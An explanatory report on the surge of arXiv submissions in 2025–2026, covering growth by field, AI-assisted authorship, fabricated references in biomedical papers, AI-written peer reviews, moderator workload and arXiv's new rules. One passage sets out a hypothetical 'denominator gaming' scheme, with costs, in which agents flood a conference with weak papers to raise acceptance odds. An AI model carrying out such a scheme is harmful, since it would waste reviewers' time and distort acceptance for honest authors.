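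The 2022 acceleration came entirely from computer science. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of computer science papers grew by 24 percent a year, while the number of papers with no computer science listing grew by 8 percent, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9 percent. The acceleration began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and overlaps with the recovery from a slump after the pandemic.

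AI did drive this growth, but mostly as a subject of research. Shape of Code (2026), a software engineering blog, searched the titles and abstracts of 15,899 arXiv papers in that field for terms such as "LLM", "AI" and "agent". By February 2026, about 70 percent of the new papers contained at least one of these terms. The share about AI may be slightly lower, since a paper can mention an AI tool in passing and "agent" has other meanings.

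Contaldi's counts also help explain the sixfold growth of cs.AI that Avasthi reported. If cross-lists are included, the category only about doubled. Many papers that would once have been cross-listed in cs.AI probably now have it as their main category.

Over the same years, the share of papers that unslop flags as AI-written rose from 0.4 percent before ChatGPT to about a third. But outside computer science, three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers. Fields with more AI-written text didn't consistently grow faster, either. Quantitative biology has some of the highest rates of AI-written text, yet its output fell in 2026, while mathematics has the lowest rate in unslop's data and grew fastest. Using an LLM to polish a finished study may save the author a few days, but the author still has to do the research for the next one.

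Growth in the number of researchers explains only a small part of the surge. If submissions had grown by 9 percent a year from September 2024, arXiv would have received about 24,400 papers in September 2026. That growth would account for a fifth of the actual increase, and even that fifth includes papers from existing researchers who began to use arXiv. Training a mathematician takes years, so the number of mathematicians is very unlikely to have jumped in spring 2026.

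Conference deadlines can make September and October busy, because many machine learning researchers post their papers around the time they submit them to ICLR and similar conferences. Because the deadlines return every year, Contaldi's seasonal adjustment removes their usual effect, but a growing conference could still add papers. ICLR received a record number of submissions this autumn and complained of an influx of poorly written AI-generated work, according to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026). AI may therefore have caused some of the conference growth too.

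### Why mathematics grew most

Submissions accelerated in early 2026 mainly outside computer science. The table compares each field with its own earlier trend. The rows for other fields exclude papers that are also listed under computer science.

| Field | Growth per year, January 2022 to November 2025 | Papers above or below that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 | Growth, January–September 2025 to 2026 |
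|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3% | +26.5% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | +26.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | +17.7% | 33.6% |
| Economics and finance | 15.9% | +17.2% | 33.9% |
| Theoretical high-energy physics | 4.6% | +14.5% | 21.6% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | +12.3% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | +8.8% | 14.3% |
| Computer science | 24.2% | +5.5% | 33.0% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% | −3.4% |

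Computer science still grew by a third, but most of that growth continued its earlier boom. In mathematics, the year-over-year increase in papers was about 15 percent until February, then reached 32 percent in May, 79 percent in August and 108 percent in September. The number of papers in differential geometry almost tripled in a year, while numerical analysis and optimization, which rely more on computing, grew by about 60 percent.

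Contaldi concludes that AI has the largest effect where researchers can do all their work at a desk, by reasoning and writing. In the last months of 2025, shortly before the break, developers released several models that can work on their own for long periods. Mathematicians also began to disclose much more AI use in 2026, according to Abrishami's counts. It is hard to think of another cause that would double the output of pure mathematics in a year and barely affect astronomy. This does not prove that AI caused the surge, since a change unrelated to AI in the same fields would look the same in these data.

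The dates fit less well in some fields. The best single date for a change in growth is September 2025 in quantum physics, May 2025 in statistics, December 2024 in economics and September 2024 in astrophysics. Models from late 2025 can't have started those accelerations, though they may have prolonged them.

Theorists and experimenters in particle physics are a closer comparison because they share conferences and funders. Yearly growth in theory papers rose from 4 to 22 percent, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14 to 11 percent, which fits Contaldi's explanation. But both kinds of paper were about 15 percent above their earlier trends, so the result depends on the measure used.

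A survey that Contaldi cites also complicates the claim that AI caused the surge. In the survey, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent in February 2026, and economists and other social scientists the most likely. Contaldi infers that what AI can do in a field matters more than how many people in it use a particular product. The survey may also have missed mathematicians who use a chatbot instead of a coding agent.

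A change to arXiv's rules probably exaggerates the contrast with computer science. Singh notes that on October 31, 2025, arXiv began requiring proof that computer science reviews and position papers had been accepted after peer review. Contaldi can count only papers that arXiv posted, so the rule would have lowered his computer science figures just before the break, but it can't explain the rise in mathematics.

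### No explosion in economics

Making papers easier to write does not necessarily lead to more papers. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist who blogs as paulgp, points out that researchers might spend the time they save on leisure, on improving a paper, or on finding out sooner which ideas are worth pursuing. Three of his four data sources (arXiv, the National Bureau of Economic Research and SSRN) showed faster growth but not a flood of papers.

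His fourth source is submissions to the journals of the American Economic Association. These have risen recently, but partly because they had fallen before. Between 2015 and 2020, the submission fee rose from $200 to $300 for nonmembers and from $100 to $200 for members. In 2025, the association's main journal, the *American Economic Review*, still received fewer submissions than at its peak in 2018. Two of the newer journals, on applied economics and economic policy, grew substantially. Goldsmith-Pinkham suspects that the fees deter submissions. That would help editors but make the figures a poor measure of how much economists write.

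Contaldi's figures for economics look more dramatic, with growth rising from 22.5 percent in 2025 to 33.9 percent in 2026. The two analyses are compatible, because Goldsmith-Pinkham averaged growth over two years and Contaldi's group also includes finance. That group had only 418 papers in September 2026, and some of its growth may come from economists who used to post only on SSRN. Still, economists took up AI agents early and did not double their output, so access to the tools is not enough to double a field's output.

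### Do authors post more papers once they use an LLM?

The best-known evidence is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Ginsparg co-authored. It appears to be the source of the claim that LLM users post 33 percent more papers on arXiv, though its figure is 36.2 percent.

The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, including about 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN and 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv. To learn what LLM writing looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They counted authors as LLM users from the month of their first abstract that looked LLM-assisted. They left out the main AI categories so that the boom in AI research would not distort the results.

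The researchers compared each apparent user's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use. Output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. They guessed language background from authors' names and institutions, which is a crude method. On arXiv, the increase was 43.0 percent for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and 23.7 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, the figures were 88.9 and 46.2 percent. This is what one would expect if LLMs save the most time for people writing in a second language.

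The study also looked at how complex each paper's writing was, based on the length of words and sentences, and whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern. This supports Ginsparg's suspicion that polished prose could become a warning sign, but it does not mean that LLM-assisted papers as a group did worse.

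The finding about output has a serious problem, which *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) traced to the way the study dates LLM use. Suppose an author averages one paper a month, with random variation, and a detector flags a quarter of papers at random. Months with several papers are more likely to contain a flagged one. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be slow, averaging 0.75 papers. Later months average one paper as usual, so output seems to rise by a third even though the author's underlying rate hasn't changed.

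Renault and colleagues repeated the original analysis and got an average increase of about 43 percent. When they replaced the LLM detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got about 45 percent. Flagging papers at random gave about 35 percent. Running the original analysis on the years before ChatGPT gave about 12 percent. They attribute this smaller number to the detector flagging fewer papers in those years, which reduces the bias, rather than to the absence of a real LLM effect.

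Kusumegi and colleagues had acknowledged that their study could not establish cause and effect. The criticism makes its 36 percent figure unusable as an estimate of how LLMs affect output, though LLMs may still have made authors more productive by an unknown amount. The data also end in June 2024, long before current agents appeared.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. It finds more LLM-modified text in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and in papers whose first authors post often. It has a similar limitation, because LLMs may have made those authors prolific, or prolific authors may have been quicker to try LLMs.

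### Matthew Schwartz's 36 preprints

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, reportedly produced 36 preprints in three months with Claude, an example of how much one person can now produce. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the collection of programs behind this work. Claude plans a calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones when something is missing, while a person sets the targets and standards. The programs compute every number, so Claude never has to supply one from memory.

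Much of the speed comes from reusing methods across fields. Techniques that particle physicists developed for predicting collisions can also measure the evidence for one evolutionary tree over another. Methods for controlling rounding errors can check whether a measurement really exceeds the US ozone limit. The project added about a hundred new programs for one family of physics calculations alone.

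Schwartz chooses the problems and supervises the work, so he does not use BootLoops as a paper agent. His case supports the idea that AI lets an established author write far more. But the companion papers he cites are on the project's website, so they add nothing to arXiv's count. He would need 18 months to submit all 36 to arXiv under the new rate limit.

Contaldi's paper is a smaller example. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interventions from Contaldi. He estimates that the job would have taken him at least a working week without Claude. Other researchers should repeat the analysis before relying on its details. Repeating it would be fairly easy because arXiv's data are public.

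About 1,200 people working at Schwartz's pace of 12 papers a month could account for arXiv's entire increase between September 2025 and September 2026. There is no sign of that many in mathematics, where Contaldi found only 53 names on more than five papers in September 2026, and the most prolific had 12.

### New submitters or prolific authors?

In October 2025, Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, and that longtime contributors were not "going to the dark side". A year later, Boboris wrote that open repositories "across the board" were seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, but gave no per-author figures for arXiv. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education in November that their output could be explained. A high number of submissions alone is weak evidence of abuse, since the head of a large laboratory may be an author on many students'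 papers.

Both accounts of the surge could be right, because new submitters can supply most of the additional papers while the average author also posts more. The mix of new and established authors may also have changed between the two statements, because arXiv tightened its endorsement rule for newcomers in January 2026. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the rule as an attempt to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). If the rule worked, established authors would account for more of the later growth. AI tools also became much more useful to specialists that year.

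Contaldi looked for an answer in the author lists of mathematics papers:

| Mathematics papers without a computer science listing | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 |
| Different author names | 8,267 | 13,536 |
| Average papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Average authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| Papers with a single author | 1,142 | 3,049 |

He attributes about two-thirds of the growth to the larger number of authors, 18 percent to higher output per author and 15 percent to smaller teams. He concludes that most of the increase came from many people posting one or two papers each, rather than from a few prolific authors.

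That seems right about extremely prolific authors, but the figures do not show that the additional authors are new to arXiv. If 12 mathematicians each write one paper a year, one of them posts a paper in an average month. If they all start writing two papers a year, two of them post in an average month, and the number of authors appears to have doubled.

Contaldi's figures are compatible with almost no newcomers. If the mathematicians who submitted papers in 2025 had written more of them at random times, enough to match the total for 2026, the number of names in September would have risen by roughly 70 percent. It actually rose by 64 percent. This estimate assumes that all mathematicians are equally productive, which they are not.

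The growth in single-author papers is just as ambiguous. In the first nine months of 2026, they increased by 70 percent in mathematics and 71 percent in condensed matter physics, far more than papers by teams did. In quantitative biology they rose by 44 percent, while papers by teams fell by 9 percent. The growth could come from newcomers outside universities, who often write alone, or from established researchers who publish alone after giving Claude a task that once went to a student. Contaldi worries that students would get less training in the second case. arXiv's public records don't include authors' career stages, so they can't show which group is responsible.

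### How many papers came from agents?

Nobody seems to have published a count of papers by AI agents on arXiv. A rough estimate from Contaldi's figures is that, outside computer science, arXiv received about 5,800 more papers in September 2026 than it would have with the usual annual growth of 8 percent. These extra papers are about 30 percent of the papers in those fields.

Paper agents could have written some of these, but so could people who used AI but did much of the work themselves. Agents could also have written more than 5,800 papers, if their papers replaced ones that people would otherwise have written.

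Data-analysis agents like Denario are unlikely to be the main cause, given the pattern across fields. Astrophysicists helped build Denario, and their field has plenty of free, well-documented data, yet astrophysics submissions were only 9 percent above trend. Submissions in pure mathematics, where Denario did badly in 2025, doubled. More likely, people are using the much stronger general models of 2026 on theoretical problems. Their contribution probably ranges from close supervision to a single prompt.

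Disclosed AI use can't account for the whole increase in mathematics papers. In August, about 40 percent of the field's papers were beyond the number expected from its earlier growth, but only 25 percent acknowledged any AI use, by Abrishami's count. Either many authors don't report their use of AI, or something else also contributed to the increase.

arXiv already has much of the missing information. Its account records could show how many papers come from people in their first year on the site, and how many each submitter sends per month, including rejected ones. Those figures would largely settle the question of new versus prolific submitters.

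Identifying agents' papers would take more work. arXiv could ask every submitter which parts of a study AI carried out, then check the answers by requesting code and work logs from a random sample. Participation would have to be mandatory. Developers of paper agents could also publish how many manuscripts their systems complete, but they can't easily track free software like Denario when it runs on other people's computers. Some completed manuscripts may also never reach arXiv.

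## What does the surge cost moderators, reviewers and readers?

The surge mainly takes up time, mostly that of people who did not write the papers. Denario can draft a paper for about $4. If an expert's time is worth $60 an hour, the four minutes a moderator spends reading that draft are worth just as much. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, so the value of their time doesn't appear in its accounts.

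*Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post on scholarly publishing, compares the surge to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a website with requests that take little effort to send and much more to answer. The comparison fits this imbalance in effort well, though most authors surely mean no harm.

### Tickets, holds and delays

The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, according to Boboris. That is about one ticket for every 4.5 papers. In all of 2023, arXiv received 208,493 submissions and 30,000 tickets, or one for every seven papers. Monthly submissions have since grown 2.3-fold and monthly tickets about 3.6-fold. If the average ticket takes 10 minutes, September's tickets took 1,500 hours, which is full-time work for about nine people at an organization with only about 30 staff.

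arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, or one for every 85 papers a month. To keep that ratio in September 2026, it would have needed about 475. The number of papers per moderator also varies widely between fields, since close to half of all papers are in computer science.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps lead arXiv's moderation, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. Contaldi's count of prolific mathematicians would miss many of these authors, because someone who submits ten papers and gets one through looks like an ordinary author in the public record.

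arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", of dense AI-written papers, and of "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. A thin paper can be perfectly correct. The moderator then has to decide whether it is worth posting at all, which is often harder than recognizing a crank.

Moderators are also rejecting a larger share of papers. The rejection rate was about 2 percent in early 2022 and has risen sharply since 2023. In July 2026 Sigurdsson told CERN Courier that rejection rates had climbed and that the number of papers on hold had climbed even faster, but he gave no percentages. At 40,000 submissions a month, a 2 percent rejection rate would mean 800 rejections, and a 10 percent rate would mean 4,000.

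Holds take extra work because a moderator or staff member has to come back to the paper, and many held papers are rejected anyway. Some cases need an investigation. Sigurdsson said that in several instances, people with no connection to a large scientific collaboration had listed it as an author without telling it. Software can help find suspect papers, but arXiv has to test each new tool before using it, and the tools soon go out of date as AI models improve and authors adapt.

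### Why a quick look no longer works

Moderators used to rely on the writing to decide which papers needed a closer look. An invented example shows why this saved so much time. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 papers are sound and 100 have no real content:

| | Fluent and sound | Fluent but empty | Clumsy but sound | Clumsy and empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 850 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| With LLMs | 895 | 95 | 5 | 5 |

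Before LLMs, a moderator could catch 90 of the 100 empty papers by closely reading the 140 clumsy ones. With LLMs, the same strategy catches only five. To find the other 95, the moderator has to examine 990 fluent papers, even though the share of empty papers hasn't changed. If that share also rises, a moderator who reads only the clumsy papers closely will miss even more.

Ginsparg told Singh that moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day. He has also said that even skimming the full text now often isn't enough. A polished but empty paper now takes almost no effort to produce. In 54 seconds, Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, used OpenAI's writing tool Prism to write up an experiment he had never performed.

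At about a minute per paper, 40,000 papers take moderators 667 hours a month. The table shows how much time a closer look would add, counting 160 hours a month as one full-time job.

| Extra minutes per paper | Extra hours per month | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 4 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 13 |
| 5 | 3,333 | 21 |
| 10 | 6,667 | 42 |

Three more minutes per paper might be enough to check whether the conclusion returns to the claims in the abstract. If 205 moderators shared the work equally, each would spend almost 10 more hours a month, on top of a little over three now. Following a difficult proof can take days, so even with the extra time, moderation would not come close to peer review.

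Moderators could save time by trusting authors they know. If that left only a quarter of the papers needing 10 extra minutes each, the additional work would fall to about 1,700 hours. But this would put newcomers at a further disadvantage, and it would miss established authors who have started posting work they haven't checked.

### Fake references in medical papers

Readers also have more papers to sort through. A mathematician who skims every new title in differential geometry had almost three times as many to get through in September 2026 as a year earlier. And readers can no longer assume that every work a paper cites exists.

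The largest study of this problem covers biomedical journals. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) examined 2,471,758 papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. It counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication, whether an LLM or a person had made it up.

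The papers contained about 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a record in the main biomedical database. Their software looked up each number and compared the record with the reference in the paper. It filtered out mismatches caused by formatting, and an LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out others, such as informally shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large databases. The researchers treated a reference as an ordinary error if the work turned up under a different number, and called it fabricated if the work wasn't in any of the four databases.

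They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the problem was growing quickly:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which grew faster because some papers contain several. Even in early 2026, the software found no fabricated references in more than 99 percent of papers.

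Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 references without knowing how the software had classified them. They confirmed about 91 percent of those it had called fabricated, though they agreed with one another only moderately. The test did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. The software also skipped all references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented work may well have none, so the true number of fabricated references could be considerably higher.

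AI is the most likely reason for the increase in fake references, but the study doesn't prove it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the researchers also considered changes in which journals the database covers and more activity by paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the rate didn't begin to rise sharply until mid-2024. The researchers attribute this gap to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, which is too short to explain all of it. Many authors probably started using LLMs some time after ChatGPT's release.

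Most affected papers contained one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked did not exist. The fake references named real urologists and gave plausible dates, so a reader would have had to look them up to find out. According to Columbia Nursing, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. Some of the invented works already appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

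These results do not measure arXiv, which covers other fields and has no peer review. At the rate found in biomedical papers in early 2026, about 1,400 of the roughly 390,000 papers arXiv may receive this year would contain a fabricated reference. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, in Times Higher Education, quotes a critic of arXiv's penalties for hallucinated references who expects thousands of such papers a year and warns that judging each case and hearing the appeals would be onerous. His number is plausible, but the biomedical rate is not evidence for it.

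### Reviewers use AI too

Many arXiv papers also go to a conference or journal, where several people may each spend hours reviewing a paper that took minutes to write. According to ScienceAlert, peer review was struggling before AI because researchers have little time or incentive for this unpaid work.

Some reviewers now have an LLM write their reviews. Pangram ran its detector on about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from ICLR and classed 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed at least some AI involvement. The detector classed 61 percent of the papers as mostly human-written and only several hundred as fully AI-generated.

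Pangram counted 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews, which implies roughly 76,000 reviews in total, or about four per paper. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about three in five papers received at least one. A detector can't show whether a reviewer read the paper and only used an LLM to write up their notes. But if the LLM also judged the paper, the authors may have received little useful information. The AI reviewer in the study by Zhang and colleagues could barely distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

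If a careful review takes three hours, 76,000 reviews take 228,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time for a year. A reviewer can save almost all of those three hours by pasting the paper into a chatbot, so the temptation is easy to understand, but the authors and organizers bear the consequences.

ICLR's organizers also had to deal with hallucinated references. ICLR (2026) reports that the program chairs manually checked every flagged reference and that at least three people looked at each affected paper. The chairs then rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and gave the authors a chance to appeal.

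Journals have similar problems. In *Writing a paper is no longer a signal*, Lemire (2026) says that weekly submissions to a well-established journal he edits were low through the spring, then rose sharply to a peak of 112 manuscripts. If an editor needs 15 minutes to decide whether a manuscript deserves a full review, that week's submissions would take 28 hours. Lemire, a computer scientist at the University of Quebec, says that highly productive professors might once have written five solid manuscripts a year, while he could now produce one every other day with AI agents. He expects the prestige of writing papers to vanish. His figures come from a single journal and don't show how many of the manuscripts were AI-written or bad.

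Better evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal. *Flooded Zones Part 1*, by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, found that submissions had risen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, even though submissions with little or no AI text had declined. Manuscripts with more AI text were also harder to read, with longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization". The editors therefore have more manuscripts to read, and many take more effort.

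A further worry, still only a hypothesis, is "denominator gaming". Because many conferences accept a fairly stable share of submissions, someone could use agents to submit many plausible but weak papers, expecting them to be rejected, so that the conference would accept more of the others.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 30 percent, or 3,000. If an attacker adds 2,000 fake papers and the conference still accepts 30 percent, it accepts 3,600. If reviewers reject all the fakes, a genuine paper's chance of acceptance rises from 30 to 36 percent.

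The scheme seems a poor investment for most people, because the benefit is shared among all genuine authors. An attacker with five genuine papers would gain 0.3 acceptances on average. At $4 per fake, that is about $27,000 for each additional acceptance. A large laboratory with 100 papers would pay only about $1,300, so the scheme would make more sense for a laboratory willing to risk its reputation. Organizers could defeat it by leaving obviously weak papers out of the total when they decide how many to accept. But a flood of weak papers submitted in good faith would have the same effect on acceptances and exhaust reviewers just as much.

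### What cheaper writing is good for

The loss of fluent prose as a signal also has a benefit. In the invented example above, 50 sound papers looked suspicious before LLMs only because their authors wrote clumsily, and LLMs reduced that number to five. Many who benefit are probably scientists writing in a second language. Small research groups benefit too, because LLMs can help them with code, figures and editing that a large laboratory would assign to staff.

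Avasthi argues that AI-assisted work is still human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. She objects that arXiv now lets its volunteers' available time determine how much science enters the record each month. AI made her own post easier to write: she gave Claude a list of grievances and ideas, had it organize them, and revised the draft where she disagreed. She is right that the value of the next paper doesn't depend on how many moderators arXiv has. But without some way to tell good papers from bad ones, posting everything would only shift the work of sorting them from moderators to readers.

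AI can do some of that work, especially narrow checks such as looking up references. If an average arXiv paper has 40 references, 40,000 papers contain 1.6 million. That is far too many for volunteers to look up, but software could do it. Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers run such checks before peer review. People would still have to confirm the results. In the biomedical study, 9 percent of the flagged references were false alarms, and at that rate automatic penalties would hit many innocent authors.

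Judging a whole paper is harder. *Flooded Zones Part 1* suggests that journals train their own AI reviewers on papers from their field and use them as a first filter. This could save a lot of time, but a model trained on a journal's past acceptances may learn to reject work that looks unfamiliar. AI reviewers that read only the text did badly in the experiment with 936 agents, so such a filter should at least examine the code.

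## What has arXiv done about it, and has it worked?

arXiv has introduced five restrictions since October 2025, and it now receives more papers than ever. The rules may still be doing some good. Several of them target papers that moderators would have rejected anyway, and the monthly totals don't seem to include rejected papers. arXiv could therefore be saving its moderators a lot of time without any drop in the public count, but it doesn't seem to have published figures that would show this.

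| In force since | Rule | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need proof of peer review | Surveys that an LLM can write on request |
| January 21, 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorser | Fraudulent submissions |
| February 11, 2026 | Every paper needs a full English version | Papers that most readers can't read |
| May 2026 | One-year suspension for unchecked LLM output | Authors who don't read their own papers |
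| October 1, 2026 | Two submissions per person per calendar month | A small group of authors who take up much of the moderators' time |

### Surveys and position papers

arXiv's computer science section considers survey and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, under a rule that arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). A survey, or review article, summarizes earlier research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Authors have to send proof of peer review and acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject a paper that arrives without it. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research articles.

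arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of an old practice, according to 404 Media. It had never taken many surveys, but moderators let some in when the subject was of academic interest and the author was a known researcher. That became impractical once LLMs could write surveys, which need no new results. The computer science section was getting hundreds a month, and arXiv complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Other sections may adopt the same rule if they run into the same problem.

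The rule may have had some effect in its first month. Computer science submissions fell by 17 percent from October to November 2025, mostly because researchers submit mainly on weekdays, and November had 20 of them to October's 23. At October's rate per weekday, arXiv would have received about 11,900 computer science papers in November, but it received about 11,400. The loss of hundreds of surveys could explain a shortfall of that size, but so could Thanksgiving or the timing of conference deadlines.

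Even if the rule caused the whole shortfall, the shortfall is only about 4 percent of the field's papers. Elazar and Antoniak found far more AI-generated papers outside the survey category than in it. Authors can also get around the rule by adding a small experiment to a survey and calling it a research article.

The rule's main drawback is delay, since a survey of a fast-moving subject may be out of date by the time a journal accepts it. The rule also gives more work to journal and conference reviewers, who already have too much to read. Avasthi objected in autumn 2025 that supporters of open science were starting to build journals by accident, because they turned to filters whenever AI made them nervous.

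Some of the excluded papers have moved elsewhere. Stanford's library has invited the university's computer scientists to post their surveys and position papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that other authors can cite. Researchers at less wealthy institutions may not have such an alternative.

### Endorsers and English versions

Since January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough for a newcomer to post on arXiv without an endorsement.

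People who have already posted in the same section are exempt, according to Library Learning Space. In mathematics, an account may also qualify automatically if its owner has an institutional email address and has claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*, an arXiv help page. A doctoral student whose adviser submitted their first joint paper may therefore be able to post the second one without asking anyone.

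The rule makes it harder to open many throwaway accounts, because somebody has to vouch for each one, but it does little about people who already have access. Contaldi found that growth outside computer science sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, just as the rule took effect, so the increase in other papers more than offset any papers the rule kept out.

Endorsement is hardest to get for people who don't know anyone in the field. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes raising this problem with arXiv in January and proposing that it hold a newcomer's paper until its own reviewers had examined it. The researcher then disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but the problem is real. However, the proposal would give arXiv more papers to review, which the endorsement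 rule is supposed to prevent.

The English-language rule has less to do with AI papers. arXiv used to require only an abstract in English, but since February 11 it has required a full English version. Slator, a news site about translation, reports that arXiv presented this as a way to make research accessible to more people. Only about 1 percent of submissions were in other languages, according to the news site Slashdot. At 20,000 papers a month, that is about 200 papers, so the rule can't have had much effect on the surge.

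Authors may use an AI translator as long as the result is faithful to the original. In a 2025 test of translation between Chinese and English, GPT-5-high scored nearly 77, against a benchmark of 80 for human experts. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, calls AI translation "good but not good enough" and advises authors to check it. But an author who reads little English can't check a translation properly, and in mathematics one wrong word can change a theorem. The author is still responsible for every mistake in the translation.

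### A year's suspension for unchecked text

In mid-May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced on X that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked an LLM's output. 404 Media quotes him as reasoning that readers then can't trust anything in the paper. CERN Courier describes the suspension as enforcement of arXiv's existing broad content standards rather than a new rule.

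Dietterich's examples of such evidence are hallucinated references and comments that the LLM addressed to its user. In such a comment, the LLM might offer to change the summary it has just written or explain that the numbers in a table are only illustrative. A high score from an AI detector presumably wouldn't be enough, because detectors make mistakes and arXiv allows AI-assisted writing.

References are harder to judge. If a cited title matches nothing in any database, an LLM probably invented it, but it could also belong to an obscure report or be the author's own translation, so somebody has to check each case.

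arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about one that is already online. According to the news summary site Particle News, a moderator has to document the problem and the chair of the section has to confirm it before arXiv imposes a suspension. The author can appeal.

Steinn Sigurdsson told CERN Courier in July that authors can request reinstatement after their year-long suspension. Depending on the reason for the suspension, some will then have to submit peer-reviewed work, but this restriction typically ends after three such papers. The rule may therefore be less harsh than early reports suggested. Dietterich had written that after the year, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them, and Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent.

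An author suspended in June 2026 could therefore ask to return in June 2027. If journals had accepted three of the author's papers by then, the extra requirement might add little delay. An author who only started writing in June 2027 could easily have to wait until 2028.

arXiv typically holds all the co-authors responsible, so one person's careless bibliography can cost four colleagues a year as well. This applies only if they consented to being authors. If a submitter has added someone without their knowledge, arXiv treats it as serious misconduct and generally refers the case to the submitter's institution. It also wouldn't suspend a physics collaboration of thousands because one member had posted a bad paper without permission. It would let the collaboration impose the main penalty, though it might still suspend that member.

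The suspension also targets people who keep submitting hopeless papers. In a post quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurdsson wrote that some of what arXiv rejects is "really really egregious" and that the penalty is largely there to stop repeat attempts. If it works, most of the benefit will come from preventing submissions that arXiv would have rejected anyway.

Research integrity specialists disagree about whether arXiv can enforce the rule. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education that science has many rules but few ways to enforce them, and she welcomed this one as a measure against paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University expects thousands of offending papers a year and doubts that the rule will work on that scale. He bases that estimate on a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including Ginsparg, which found nearly 150,000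 hallucinated references on four preprint servers in 2025.

If there are 3,000 of these papers a year and each takes two hours to investigate, including any appeal, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about three people working full time. arXiv could afford this, but section chairs are unlikely to have that much spare time.

Richardson also worries that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the others will have little reason to check their references. That concern is fair for people who post one bad paper, but the penalty can deter people who post in bulk even if arXiv misses most of their papers. If arXiv catches 5 percent of offending papers, someone who posts ten has a 40 percent chance of being caught at least once.

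The Next Web notes that the rule can't catch less obvious faults, such as invented data, plausible but false claims, or fluent text without substance. Denario, for example, takes its reference details from arXiv's own records, so its paper about peptide structures that nobody could find might well have passed.

### Two papers a month

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month. Before that, it had no fixed monthly limit, and moderators restricted people at their discretion. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, so anyone far above it was easy to spot. With AI, that limit is no longer clear.

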